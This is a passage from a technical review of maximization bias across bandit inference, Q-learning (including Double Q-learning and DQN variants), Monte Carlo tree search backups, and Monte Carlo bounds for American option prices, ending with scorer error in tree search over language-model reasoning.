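Nie and colleagues propose a conditional likelihood method, which estimates the arms' true values as those that make the observed rewards most likely, given the exact sequence of arms the algorithm pulled. For greedy and UCB, this likelihood changes abruptly where the algorithm would have chosen a different arm, so they smooth it by adding random noise to the algorithm's choices. They compared the method with inverse-probability weighting and with held-out samples, for which the experimenter draws two rewards at every pull, one to guide the algorithm and one to estimate the arm's value. The table gives their results for ε-greedy, with each mean squared error as a percentage of the plain average's.

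| Arms and rounds | Bias of plain average | Bias left by conditional likelihood | Error, conditional likelihood | Error, held-out samples | Error, dividing by e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 8 rounds | −0.25 | 7% | 76% | 123% | 295% |
| 2 arms, 16 rounds | −0.25 | 2% | 52% | 123% | 244% |
| 5 arms, 20 rounds | −0.31 | 9% | 94% | 123% | 399% |
| 5 arms, 40 rounds | −0.27 | 9% | 62% | 135% | 290% |

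Conditional likelihood is the only method here that reduces both bias and error. But the analyst needs to know the exact algorithm and the shape of the reward distribution. The experimenter also has to add noise while collecting the data, so the method can't correct an experiment that is already finished.

Fresh samples of an arm, taken after the algorithm has finished, give an unbiased estimate of its mean without such knowledge, as in a split trial. Extra pulls of the apparently best arm lose little reward, but each extra pull of a poor arm loses the full gap between its mean and the best arm's. In the three-pull case, the third pull is already a fresh sample of the leader, so on its own it is an unbiased estimate of that arm's mean, with a standard error of 1.

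Cohen and Sackrowitz's two-stage estimator combines such a sample with earlier data. *Unbiased estimation in two-stage adaptive enrichment designs* (2026) uses the same averaging argument to prove unbiasedness in trials that continue only with a selected group of patients. *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) examines how much inference from experiments run in batches can improve on using only the last batch.

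Dawid's argument about selection applies to adaptive sampling too, so a Bayesian with the right prior needs no extra correction. Shrinkage also works in the right direction. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it moves an arm's average halfway to zero after one pull but only a third of the way after two, so the low average of an arm abandoned after one pull gets the larger correction.

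### How slowly the bias fades

Until recently, the size of the bias under standard algorithms was known only from bounds, simple cases and simulations. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated it for long experiments with UCB algorithms whose bonus is f/√n after n pulls. In UCB1, the classic version, f is √(2 ln T). The result depends on the arm:

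- If one arm is strictly the best, the bias of its average is negligible.
- For an inferior arm, the bias is roughly proportional to one over its number of pulls. Its small sample is a much bigger problem than the bias.
- If m arms tie for best, the z-statistic of each (its error divided by its standard error) averages −(1 − 1/m)σ/f, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

With three tied arms and σ close to 1, the z-statistic averages −0.18 after 1,000 rounds of UCB1 and still −0.13 after a million. The bias of the sample mean, measured in standard errors, is about twice as large, because the z-statistic gives more weight to runs with many pulls. After 1,000 rounds, a test of whether an arm is worse than some standard has a false alarm rate of 6.8 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. A test of whether the arm is better has a rate below 5 percent, and in a two-sided test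 the two errors nearly cancel.

A larger bonus reduces the bias but makes the algorithm explore more. Regret grows in proportion to f², and the bias of the z-statistic shrinks in proportion to 1/f, so halving the bias quadruples the regret. Wang and colleagues also give a correction, which adds (1 − 1/m)σ/f to the z-statistic. It requires m, the number of tied arms, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. Wang and colleagues prove their results for exact ties and fixed gaps, and only conjecture that nearly tied arms behave like tied ones.

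UCB1 is stable, meaning that the number of times it pulls each arm becomes predictable as the experiment grows, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid in the limit. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that Thompson sampling is stable for inferior arms and for a single best arm, but not for arms that tie for best. The tied arms' shares of the pulls stay random however long the experiment runs. Their averages follow a non-normal distribution that depends only on the number of tied arms, so a computer can simulate it and produce valid intervals.

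*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead changes the algorithm, adding a bonus to each arm's estimated mean. This makes the algorithm stable, so the ordinary confidence intervals are valid again. But the bonus also increases exploration, which is not always acceptable. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) finds that some UCB-type algorithms designed for the lowest possible worst-case regret are unstable.

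### Rerunning the experiment on a computer

Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, use simulation for a wider range of designs. To test whether an arm's true value could be, say, 0.4, they simulate the whole experiment many times with that arm set to 0.4 and check whether the observed average would be unusual. The simulation also needs values for the other arms. When these were set to their observed averages, the false alarm rate was up to 12 percentage points too high in a design that samples two arms equally and then commits to the leader. Setting the other arms slightly above their observed averages fixes this. The arm under test then gets fewer pulls in the simulation, so its simulated averages vary more and the test becomes more cautious.

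Cho and colleagues reanalysed a 1,000-observation experiment in which Offer-Westort and colleagues used Thompson sampling to compare wordings of ballot measures on Amazon's MTurk platform. For the three least popular proposals, the new intervals were up to about half as wide as the published ones. For some of the most popular, they were slightly wider than those of the best existing method. The guarantee holds only for large samples and for the types of design that Cho and colleagues analysed.

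### Adaptive trials in medicine

Medical researchers rarely measure the bias. In *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, Song, Williams and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 health studies, most of them about methods for trials that shift patients towards the treatment that is doing better. Bias was relevant to 35 of the studies, but only 8 measured it. Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference between treatments, was relevant to 32 studies, and 26 of them measured it. Song and colleagues found no agreement on a single correction for the bias.

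The review also shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. In a simulated trial, a bandit rule called the Gittins index gave 88 percent of 116 patients the better treatment, compared with 50 percent under equal randomization, but reduced power from 90 to 24 percent. In another simulation, a milder rule gave 58 percent of 600 patients the better treatment and, combined with an analysis designed for it, raised power from 74 to 85 percent.

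## Q-learning at the roulette table: the maximum inside a value update

A bandit algorithm faces the same arms in every round. In most reinforcement learning problems, however, an action changes the situation, or state, in which the learner makes its next choice. The action's value then includes later rewards, which the learner usually has to estimate from its own value estimates for the next state. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the highest of those estimates, so the selection effect occurs inside the learning process.

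### A target that contains a maximum

The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 now.

Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then computes a target,

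r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. It moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards this target, by a fraction called the learning rate.

If the estimates for s′ are noisy but individually unbiased, the target is too high on average by γ times their maximization bias. A breeder who overestimates the best wheat variety makes that mistake once, but in Q-learning the excess becomes part of the estimate for s, which then enters the target for the state before s. Researchers call this use of estimates to compute other estimates bootstrapping, a term unrelated to the resampling method of the same name.

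The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors don't come from random rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero and have a root-mean-square size of e. They show that the highest estimate is too high by at least e/√(m−1). It is too high by exactly this amount when m − 1 estimates are slightly and equally too high and one is far too low. With five actions, the minimum is e/2.

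### How the excess accumulates

Thrun and Schwartz first analysed the problem in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993), after several researchers had found that Q-learning failed when combined with neural networks. They assumed that each estimate has an independent error, uniform between −ε and ε. In the worst case, where all n actions in the next state are equally good, the target is too high by γε(n−1)/(n+1) on average, where γ is the discount factor. Thrun and Schwartz expected the excess to be near this maximum in navigation, where several moves often lead to equally good places, and near zero in games, where few moves are good.

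Suppose only the last move on a path to a goal earns a reward, which is 1. The learner values that move correctly but overestimates by the full amount at every earlier step. Each earlier move's learned value is then γ times the sum of the next move's learned value and c. The table shows the results for five actions and ε = 0.1, which make c about 0.067.

| Moves before the last one | True value, γ = 0.9 | Learned value | True value, γ = 0.95 | Learned value |
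|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.27 |

After k steps the excess is c(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ), which approaches γc/(1−γ) as k grows. Discounting limits the accumulation because an error made near the goal is multiplied by γ at each step back. Without discounting, the excess would grow by c at every step.

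With γ at 0.9, the learned values are much too high but still fall with distance from the goal, so the learner can find its way there. With γ at 0.95, they rise with distance, so moving away from the goal looks better than approaching it. The order reverses when γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.9375 in this example. This is Thrun and Schwartz's condition for failure.

Lowering γ causes a different problem, because it makes the values of moves far from the goal almost equal. Even if every later value is correct, a single overestimate can then reverse the order of two neighbouring moves. For a path of 60 steps with five actions per state, Thrun and Schwartz calculate that no γ avoids this unless ε is below 0.0094, less than one percent of the reward at the goal.

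They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle. With their best method for estimating values, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or more. This alone is weak evidence of harm from overestimation, because a high γ can slow learning for other reasons. Stronger evidence comes from one type of neural network, which often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

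### Roulette

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Van Hasselt gave Q-learning a choice between 170 roulette bets of $1 and walking away, which ends the game and pays nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and after each one the learner has the same choice again. The best policy is to walk away at once, so the true value of a typical bet is −$0.053. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated the estimates for all 171 actions.

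After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n in the nth trial, Q-learning valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67. A learning rate of 1/n^0.8 gave lower values, $9.58 to $9.64, but a learner that acted on either set of estimates would never leave the table.

A winning bet on a single number gains $35. One early win can raise the estimate for that bet to about $35, which raises the next target for every other bet by up to 0.95 × $35, or about $33. Because all the bets lead back to the same state, the excess also raises later targets for the bet it came from. A learning rate of 1/n can hardly undo this, because it gives the early, inflated targets as much weight as the later ones. Even if all the noise stopped after trial 100,000, halving the estimates would take more than 400,000 times as many trials. With the other learning rate, the factor would be about three.

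Van Hasselt distinguishes this overestimation from deliberate optimism, such as the UCB bonus for arms with few pulls, because Q-learning greatly overvalued bets it had already tried 100,000 times. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derives separate upper limits on how long positive and negative errors can last, and the limit for negative errors is tighter. Lee notes that this difference between upper limits is only indirect evidence that positive errors last longer.

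Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, applies sample splitting to the update. The learner keeps two sets of estimates based on separate experience, and uses one to pick the best action in the next state and the other to value it. At the roulette table, its estimates approached the true values much sooner, without significant underestimation. Splitting underestimates the highest value by the amount that the action picked by the first set falls short of the best one, and here a wrong choice costs only about five cents.

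### A losing branch

Sutton and Barto devised a smaller example in which the bias leads to bad choices. Every episode starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where each of several actions ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Going left therefore earns less on average than going right, whichever action follows.

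Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, ran this example with eight actions in B, no discounting and a learning rate of 0.1. The ε-greedy learner picked a random action 10 percent of the time, so it had to go left in at least 5 percent of episodes. Q-learning strongly overvalued going left at first, and after 500 episodes it still went left almost twice as often as this minimum. Double Q-learning went left about 6 percent of the time. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) also found that double Q-learning stayed slightly above the 5 percent minimum in this example.

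The estimates all start at zero, so the target for going left cannot be negative until all eight actions in B have negative estimates. That takes at least eight visits to B, and usually more, because a lucky reward leads the learner to repeat the same action. Repeating the action also eventually corrects its estimate, as it does for the leading arm of a bandit.

### When the bias changes behaviour

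If every action value is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions and the learner's behaviour don't change. At the roulette table, the overestimate was almost equal across the 170 bets, and it did harm only because the value of walking away was not overestimated.

The highest estimate overshoots by different amounts when some branches are noisier than others or offer more actions. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, analyse a two-sided version of the two-state example. Suppose the left branch has two actions that each earn 0.1 on average, the right branch has ten that each lose 0.1, every action has a standard deviation of 1, and there is no discounting. After 16 tries of each action, the highest estimate averages 0.24 on the left and 0.28 on the right, so the losing branch looks better. After 100 tries, the averages are 0.16 and 0.05, so the left branch correctly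 looks better.

Splitting can cause the opposite error and make a branch with one good action among several bad ones look worse than it is. Döring and colleagues note that Q-learning and double Q-learning can both fail on the same problem, the first by overestimating values and the second by underestimating them. Their method therefore estimates how noisy the returns from each action are and relies more on the double update where the noise is large.

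An algorithm can choose better actions without estimating values much more accurately. Van Hasselt also tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on a small grid where each step before the goal earned −12 or +10 at random. After 10,000 steps, double Q-learning had a clearly better policy, although its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer to the truth than Q-learning's.

### Between the maximum and the split estimate

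The correct target contains the largest of the true action values in the next state, so each update has to estimate the largest mean of several populations. No unbiased estimator of that mean exists when the errors are normal, but an algorithm can compromise between the plain maximum, which tends to be too high, and the split estimate, which tends to be too low.

The weighted estimator, which D'Eramo and colleagues proposed in 2016, averages all the estimates, weighting each by the probability that its action is the best. Waltz and Okhrin's two-sample-test estimator tests every action against the action with the highest estimate, then takes an unweighted average of the highest estimate and those of all actions that are not significantly worse. At a significance level of 50 percent, only the highest estimate remains, so the result is the plain maximum. Stricter levels keep more actions in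 the average and so lower the result.

For example, suppose two actions have estimates of 10 and 9, each with a standard error of 1. The maximum is 10. The weighted estimator gives the first action a weight of 0.76, for a result of 9.76. A test at the 10 percent level finds no significant difference, so the two estimates are averaged to give 9.5. If the second estimate were 8, the test would find a significant difference and the result would be 10.

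The next table gives the bias of each method for two actions with normal errors, in units of the standard error.

| True gap | Plain maximum | Weighted | Test at 10% level | Split in half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | +0.40 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The test-based estimator has a smaller typical error than the maximum when the actions are equal (0.91 against 1.00), but a larger one at a gap of 2 (1.09 against 0.95). These figures assume independent data, but the data in Q-learning are not independent, because successive targets depend on the same estimates. When Waltz and Okhrin simulated measurements that depended on earlier ones, every method became more biased, but their ranking stayed the same.

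In the two-state example, tests at the 10 percent level or stricter brought the share of left moves close to the minimum. After 500 episodes, a test at the 40 percent level did worse than ordinary Q-learning, even though it lowers each target. The best level depends on the problem, so Waltz and Okhrin also propose a version that adjusts the level during training by comparing the estimates with the rewards the learner collects.

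### Does less bias improve performance?

The first large test used DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari video games from the screen by Q-learning. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found that its value estimates were often far higher than the rewards its policy then obtained. In two games with extreme overestimates, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Their alternative, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy. Double DQN scored much higher on several games, but the two networks share many errors, so the choice of action and the estimate of its value are not fully independent.

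Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two sets of estimates, each providing values for the other's targets. Compared with Double DQN, this reduced overestimation in 42 of 57 Atari games and improved performance in 47. The average score, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, rose by 31 percent.

Reducing the bias further did not improve the scores. In the main version, the two sets of estimates shared most of a network. Giving each set its own network often turned the overestimates into underestimates, and the gain over Double DQN fell to 23 percent. In tests on 11 games, also training the two networks on strictly separate data lowered the estimates again and made performance much worse. Sample splitting has a drawback here too, because a network that trains on half the data has to generalize more.

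The 31 percent gain may not come entirely from lower bias, because the new method also updates its network half as often. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates, overestimation stayed below Double DQN's but the scores fell. But updating Double DQN less often did not improve it, so the lower update rate cannot explain the whole gain.

Other recent results also support some correction. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports much worse performance after removing a step that discards the highest values from the target. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) describes a variant of DQN that overestimates less than the original in every game tested, and notes that lower overestimation has historically gone with better performance. But correction can also slow convergence. In an experiment in *Gradual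 Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), learning converged faster with targets that used the maximum of noisy values than with targets that averaged over the policy's own actions, but to values that were too high.

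## Tree search in computer Go and beyond: maximum or average backups

Q-learning builds up its value estimates over many episodes. A planning program instead estimates values afresh for the current position by simulating what could happen next. It then has to combine the estimates for several possible moves into one value for the position. Taking the highest estimate tends to overstate the position's true value, and taking the average tends to understate it.

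The possible futures of a game form a tree. Its root is the current position, each branch is a move, and each node is the position that a move leads to. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs adopted in 2006, grows this tree one simulation at a time. The program follows branches from the root to the edge of the tree, adds a new node there, and runs a playout, which continues the game with random moves until it ends. The program then passes the result back up the path, updating the value of each node by a rule called the backup.

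### Two opposite errors

Suppose a player has four possible moves, each followed by a choice of four more, for a total of 16 final positions, or leaves. Every leaf is worth zero, and one playout estimates its value with a normal error of standard deviation 1. A maximum backup gives each second-level node the highest of its four leaf values, which averages 1.03, and gives the root the highest of those four results. The root's value is therefore the largest of 16 errors, which averages 1.77. With 100 playouts per leaf, it would still average 0.18.

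An average backup would be right in this case, with a standard deviation of only 0.25. But if one of the four first moves is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, the player will pick the good move, so the position is worth 1, yet the average is 0.25. If the good move also needs one particular follow-up out of four, the average drops to 0.06. More playouts don't help unless the program directs them to the good moves.

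In a two-player game, the opponent chooses at every second level, so the program takes a minimum there. If the opponent makes the second choice in the example with 16 worthless leaves, taking the minimum makes the estimate for each first move 1.03 too low on average. Taking the maximum over the four first moves then adds back only 0.70, which leaves the root at −0.33 on average. The errors therefore partly cancel instead of accumulating, as they do when one decision maker makes every choice.

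### Coulom's measurements

Coulom measured both errors in Go on a 9 × 9 board in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006). The program, Crazy Stone, searched 1,500 positions from games against itself, and Coulom recorded the root's value each time the number of simulations doubled. The table gives the mean error and, in brackets, the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points of the final score.

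| Simulations | Average | Maximum | Coulom's mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 (6.4) | +37.0 (41.7) | −1.4 (5.3) |
| 1,024 | −4.9 (6.3) | +7.9 (9.5) | +0.1 (3.1) |
| 8,192 | −0.6 (2.2) | +1.5 (2.8) | +0.3 (1.9) |
| 65,536 | −0.5 (2.0) | +0.2 (1.8) | 0.0 (1.7) |
| 262,144 | −0.6 (1.9) | +0.3 (1.5) | 0.0 (1.4) |

After 128 simulations, most of the roughly 80 legal moves have had only one or two playouts, and the highest estimate among them is 37 points too high on a board with 81 points. Backing up the average was more accurate up to 32,768 simulations, and backing up the maximum was more accurate from 65,536 onwards.

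Coulom's mixed rule combines the two. If the best-looking move has value v after n playouts, and all the playouts through the node average m, the backed-up value is

(n·v + w·m)/(n + w).

The weight w is 162 until the node has had 1,296 playouts, and one eighth of the node's playouts after that. This is shrinkage towards a group mean, and w works like the imaginary reviews that BeerAdvocate adds to each beer. If the best move has had 100 of 400 playouts, its own value gets a weight of 38 percent. If it has had 8,000 of 10,000, the weight is 86 percent. When another move has had more playouts than the best-looking one, the rule normally uses the other move's value, because a high value from few playouts is more likely to be luck.

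Coulom found the mixed rule by trial and error, adjusting it until its value after a given number of simulations matched its value after twice as many. The "true" value in the table is also the mixed rule's value after twice as many simulations. The comparison therefore favours the mixed rule, and it can't reveal an error that stays the same when the search doubles. This can't explain the large differences at the top of the table, but it could explain the small ones at the bottom.

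Crazy Stone won the gold medal for 9 × 9 Go at the 11th Computer Olympiad. It also won 61 of 100 games against Indigo, an earlier program that combined playouts with a tree. But the two programs differed in many other ways, so these results don't measure what the backup rule contributed.

### How an average can converge

In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* proposed UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which keeps the plain average but changes which moves go into it. UCT treats every node as a separate bandit whose arms are the possible moves. It picks the move with the highest average plus a UCB bonus, which is larger for moves with few visits. As the search goes on, the best move gets nearly all the visits, so the node's average approaches that move's value.

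Suppose a node has one move worth 1 and three worth 0. The usual bonus, √(2 ln t/s) for a move with s of the node's t visits, gives each bad move about 5 of the first 100 visits, 11 of the first 1,000 and 17 of the first 10,000. If we ignore noise, the node's average at these points is 0.84, 0.97 and 0.995. Kocsis and Szepesvári give the error as proportional to (ln n)/n after n simulations. Most of the shortfall from the best move's value of 1 comes from visits to worse moves, which is a separate effect from the negative bias that adaptive visits cause in each move's own average.

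In tests on random game trees, where each move has a hidden value and the sum along the path decides the winner, UCT found the correct move after about as many leaf evaluations as alpha-beta search, the standard exact method for such games. Sampling moves uniformly and averaging the results often settled on the wrong move. Sampling uniformly and backing up maxima and minima did even worse within the number of simulations tested, although it would eventually have found the right move.

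Their proof that UCT converges has a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that one step assumes a kind of independence that fails in a tree, where the results at a node depend on earlier results below it. The logarithmic bonus works only if a node's average rarely strays far from its expected value, but even in an ordinary bandit it strays more often than the proof allows. Shah and colleagues prove convergence for a bonus proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), which grows faster than the logarithmic bonus as visits to the node increase and so forces more exploration. With this bonus, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also uses bonuses of this polynomial form, as does a 2025 analysis by Cömer and colleagues that it cites.

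### A chain of discouraging results

Convergence can take impractically long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a chain of choices between stopping and continuing. With 20 choices, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing every time earns 1. Until the search reaches the end of the chain, every reward it finds further along is lower than the reward for stopping earlier, so it keeps returning to the early exits.

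In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected the original proof and extended it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero also scores a move by its average value plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to √t/(s + 1) and to the probability that a neural network assigns to the move. If the network gives both choices equal probability, Orseau and Munos's formula implies that a chain of 20 choices takes at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷. A program could instead check every leaf of a full binary tree of that depth, which has only about a million leaves.

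Orseau and Munos give an even larger number for this case, 2²⁰⁴⁸, and 2¹⁰²⁴ for a variant of UCT with 25 choices. Both figures match their formulas only if the logarithms are natural, but the derivations require base 2. With base 2, the variant's formula gives 2¹⁶ for 25 choices, which is fewer than the 2²⁵ steps of an exhaustive search. It reaches 2¹⁰²⁴ at 32 choices.

The chain is so hard because the bonus is too small to overcome a long run of low rewards, not because the rewards are averaged. A maximum backup with the same bonus would be subject to the same bound. The proof uses only the fact that no reward found so far beyond a given point exceeds the payoff of the next exit, so neither the highest reward nor the average can exceed it. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst cases don't explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number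 of simulations.

### Two estimates that bracket an option's price

Finance has a similar problem. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. On each of several dates, the holder of an American option chooses whether to exercise it or wait. The option's price is its expected payoff under the best choices, so calculating it involves taking a maximum at every date.

*Enhanced Monte Carlo Estimates for American Option Prices* (Broadie, Glasserman and Jain, 1997) describes and improves a method that Broadie and Glasserman had developed. The method simulates a random tree in which every price branches into b possible prices on the next date, and computes two estimates from the same tree.

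The high estimate is calculated backwards from the last date. At each node, it is the larger of the payoff from exercising and the average value of the branches, discounted for interest. In their example, the fixed price is $100, the stock stands at $105.67, and the three branches pay $12.66, nothing and $8.41. Exercising pays $5.67 and the discounted average of the branches is $6.85, so the high estimate for the node is $6.85. The estimate is biased upward because the same branches determine both the choice and its value.

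The low estimate separates the two, as sample splitting does. It sets one branch aside, uses the other two to choose, and takes the value of waiting from the branch it set aside:

- Without the $12.66 branch, the others average $4.10 after discounting. Exercising looks better, and the value is $5.67.
- Without the branch that pays nothing, the others average $10.27. Waiting looks better, but the value is $0.
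- Without the $8.41 branch, the others average $6.17. Waiting looks better, and the value is $8.20.

The average of the three is $4.62. This estimate is biased downward because a choice based on fewer branches is sometimes wrong. At the root of the tree, the two estimates are $3.43 and $4.16.

Both estimates approach the true price as b increases. Broadie and Glasserman also showed that, under reasonable conditions, no unbiased estimate exists. The likely reason is that the option's value has a kink wherever exercising and waiting are equally good, and the same kind of kink makes an unbiased estimate impossible for the larger of two normal means.

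Either estimate from a single tree can be above or below the true price, so the method averages each one over many trees. The interval from the lower confidence limit of the low estimate to the upper confidence limit of the high estimate then contains the price at least as often as intended. *A Stochastic Mesh Method for Pricing High-Dimensional American Options* calls several rival methods heuristic because little can be said about how the values they converge to relate to the true price.

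For an option on the better of two assets, with four dates and 50 branches per node, the low estimate was 9.317 and the high estimate was 9.419, while the true price was 9.358. Generating half of the branches as mirror images of the other half narrowed the range to 9.350–9.370 in about the same computing time. Spreading the samples evenly narrowed it to 9.354–9.364. Both techniques reduce the noise in the average of the branches, so taking the maximum introduces less error.

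Finding nodes where the right choice is obvious also helps. If exercising would pay nothing, the holder should wait, so a single branch is enough and selection adds no bias there. Using fewer branches matters because the work grows exponentially with the number of dates. A tree with 50 branches per node has 125,000 end points for four dates and about two quadrillion for ten.

### Averaging over many choices

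Rogard, Gelman and Lu studied in 2007 whether averaging cancels the error when a tree contains many separate choices. Their decision tree first assigns a case at random to one of many groups and then offers two options. The value of the whole tree is the average, over the groups, of the better option's value. In a passage quoted in *The optimizer's curse*, they explain that trees that alternate maxima and averages are hard to evaluate because the two operations can't be merged. A tree with only maxima is easy to evaluate, because the maximum of several maxima is itself a maximum, and the same goes for a tree with only averages.

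Suppose there are 1,000 groups, both options in each are worth zero, and every estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The higher estimate in each group is 0.56 too high on average, and so is the estimated value of the whole tree. Averaging over the groups reduces the random variation to a standard error of only 0.03 but leaves the bias, which is about twenty times as large.

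Evaluating every branch thoroughly would solve the problem but requires large samples or long computation. Rogard, Gelman and Lu instead evaluated a random sample of branches and tried two corrections, the parametric bootstrap and hierarchical Bayes. As with two normal populations, a single bootstrap correction leaves more than half of the bias when the options are equally good, no matter how many groups there are. Hierarchical Bayes can do better with many groups because, like the methods for thousands of genes, it uses data from all of them to estimate how much the true values vary.

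### Between the average and the maximum

Several later backup rules have a setting that moves them gradually from the average to the maximum. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Klink and colleagues, 2019) uses a power mean, which raises each move's value to the power p, averages the results with weights proportional to visits, and takes the pth root. This gives the average when p is 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows.

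If one move is worth 1, three are worth 0 and all four have equal visits, the power mean is 0.25 for p = 1 (the average), 0.50 for p = 2 and 0.71 for p = 4. If all four moves are worth 0.5 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum is 0.10 too high on average, but the power mean with p = 4 is only about 0.02 too high. In this example, a moderate p removes most of the average's underestimate and adds little of the maximum's overestimate.

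Dam and colleagues report that their version of UCT learned faster and performed better than the original on standard planning problems. However, their proven upper limit on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln n/n)^(1/p), so it shrinks more slowly when p is larger. The actual error may shrink faster than this limit. The proof adapts the original analysis of UCT, including the lemma that Shah and colleagues say does not apply in a tree, so it is open to the same objection.

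In *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016) borrowed four backup rules from reinforcement learning. The most successful rule passes back a mixture at each step, with weight λ on the rewards the simulation received and weight 1 − λ on the highest current estimate at that node. A λ of 1 gives the plain average, and a λ of 0 gives a maximum backup.

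They tried the rules on one problem from each of 12 domains used in planning competitions, with 10,000 simulations before every action. The best λ varied across the whole range:

| Domain | Best λ |
|---|---|
| Elevators | 0 |
| Recon | 0.3 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 0.6 |
| Academic Advising | 0.7 |
| Skill Teaching | 1 |

A badly chosen λ typically did worse than any other method. A related rule computes its weights from the discount factor and needs no tuning. It was never significantly worse than the plain average and was significantly better in three domains. Khandelwal and colleagues recommend trying this rule and the pure maximum when there is no time to test many settings.

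Most of these tests sampled all actions equally often, which puts average backups at a disadvantage, because the average converges to the value of the best action only if visits concentrate on that action. But choosing actions with UCT didn't always help. In Elevators, switching from equal sampling to UCT made no difference with average backups, while switching to maximum backups helped a lot with either sampling method.

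The advantage of the maximum seems to depend on how rare good plans are. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the paper, wrote that the paper's additional experiments confirmed that the maximum works better for "needle in the haystack" problems. That fits the example with one good move, where the average dilutes the good result with three bad ones. When many plans are about equally good, averaging loses little, and the maximum mostly selects errors.

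Another approach is to choose the rule from data. *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search* (2020) searches automatically for good backup functions in Go and reports better results than earlier methods. AlphaZero, however, kept the plain average, and its results show that a program can play extremely well without a special backup rule if it directs its visits well.

### When a trained model values the leaves

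AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used a neural network instead of random playouts to estimate the value of each leaf. The average of many playouts from the same position becomes accurate because each playout has a fresh error, but a network that evaluates the same position again normally returns the same value with the same error.

Shah and colleagues guarantee that if every leaf value is within ε of the truth, the error in the root's value after n simulations is at most δε plus a term proportional to 1/√n. The factor δ is less than one because discounting reduces an error at each step back towards the root. More simulations shrink the second term towards zero but don't reduce the first.

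Averaging also protects much less against errors that are fixed. Suppose a network scores the 16 worthless leaves from the first example, and one decision maker makes both choices. While visits are few and evenly spread, the average at the root is close to the true value of zero. The estimate gets worse as the search continues, because UCT concentrates its visits on the leaf with the highest score and the average rises towards that score, which is too high by 1.77 in expectation.

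A search over a language model's reasoning has this structure. Each node is a partial solution, each branch is a possible next step, and a model trained as a scorer estimates how promising each partial solution is. There is no opponent whose choices would offset the scorer's errors. With four candidate steps at each of five levels, the tree has 1,024 leaves, and the largest of 1,024 independent normal errors averages 3.25 standard deviations. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since solutions that share most of their steps probably share some of the scorer's mistakes. A correlation of 0.75 between every pair would halve the excess to about 1.6 standard deviations.

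If a program can check final answers, it can reduce this error by completing each partial solution several times and counting how often the answer is right. These completions work like playouts, so their errors average out, but each one takes far more computation than a single score. A second scorer could estimate the value of the leaf that the first one picks, as in double Q-learning, but this removes only the errors that the two scorers don't share.

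## Best-of-N sampling with a learned scorer

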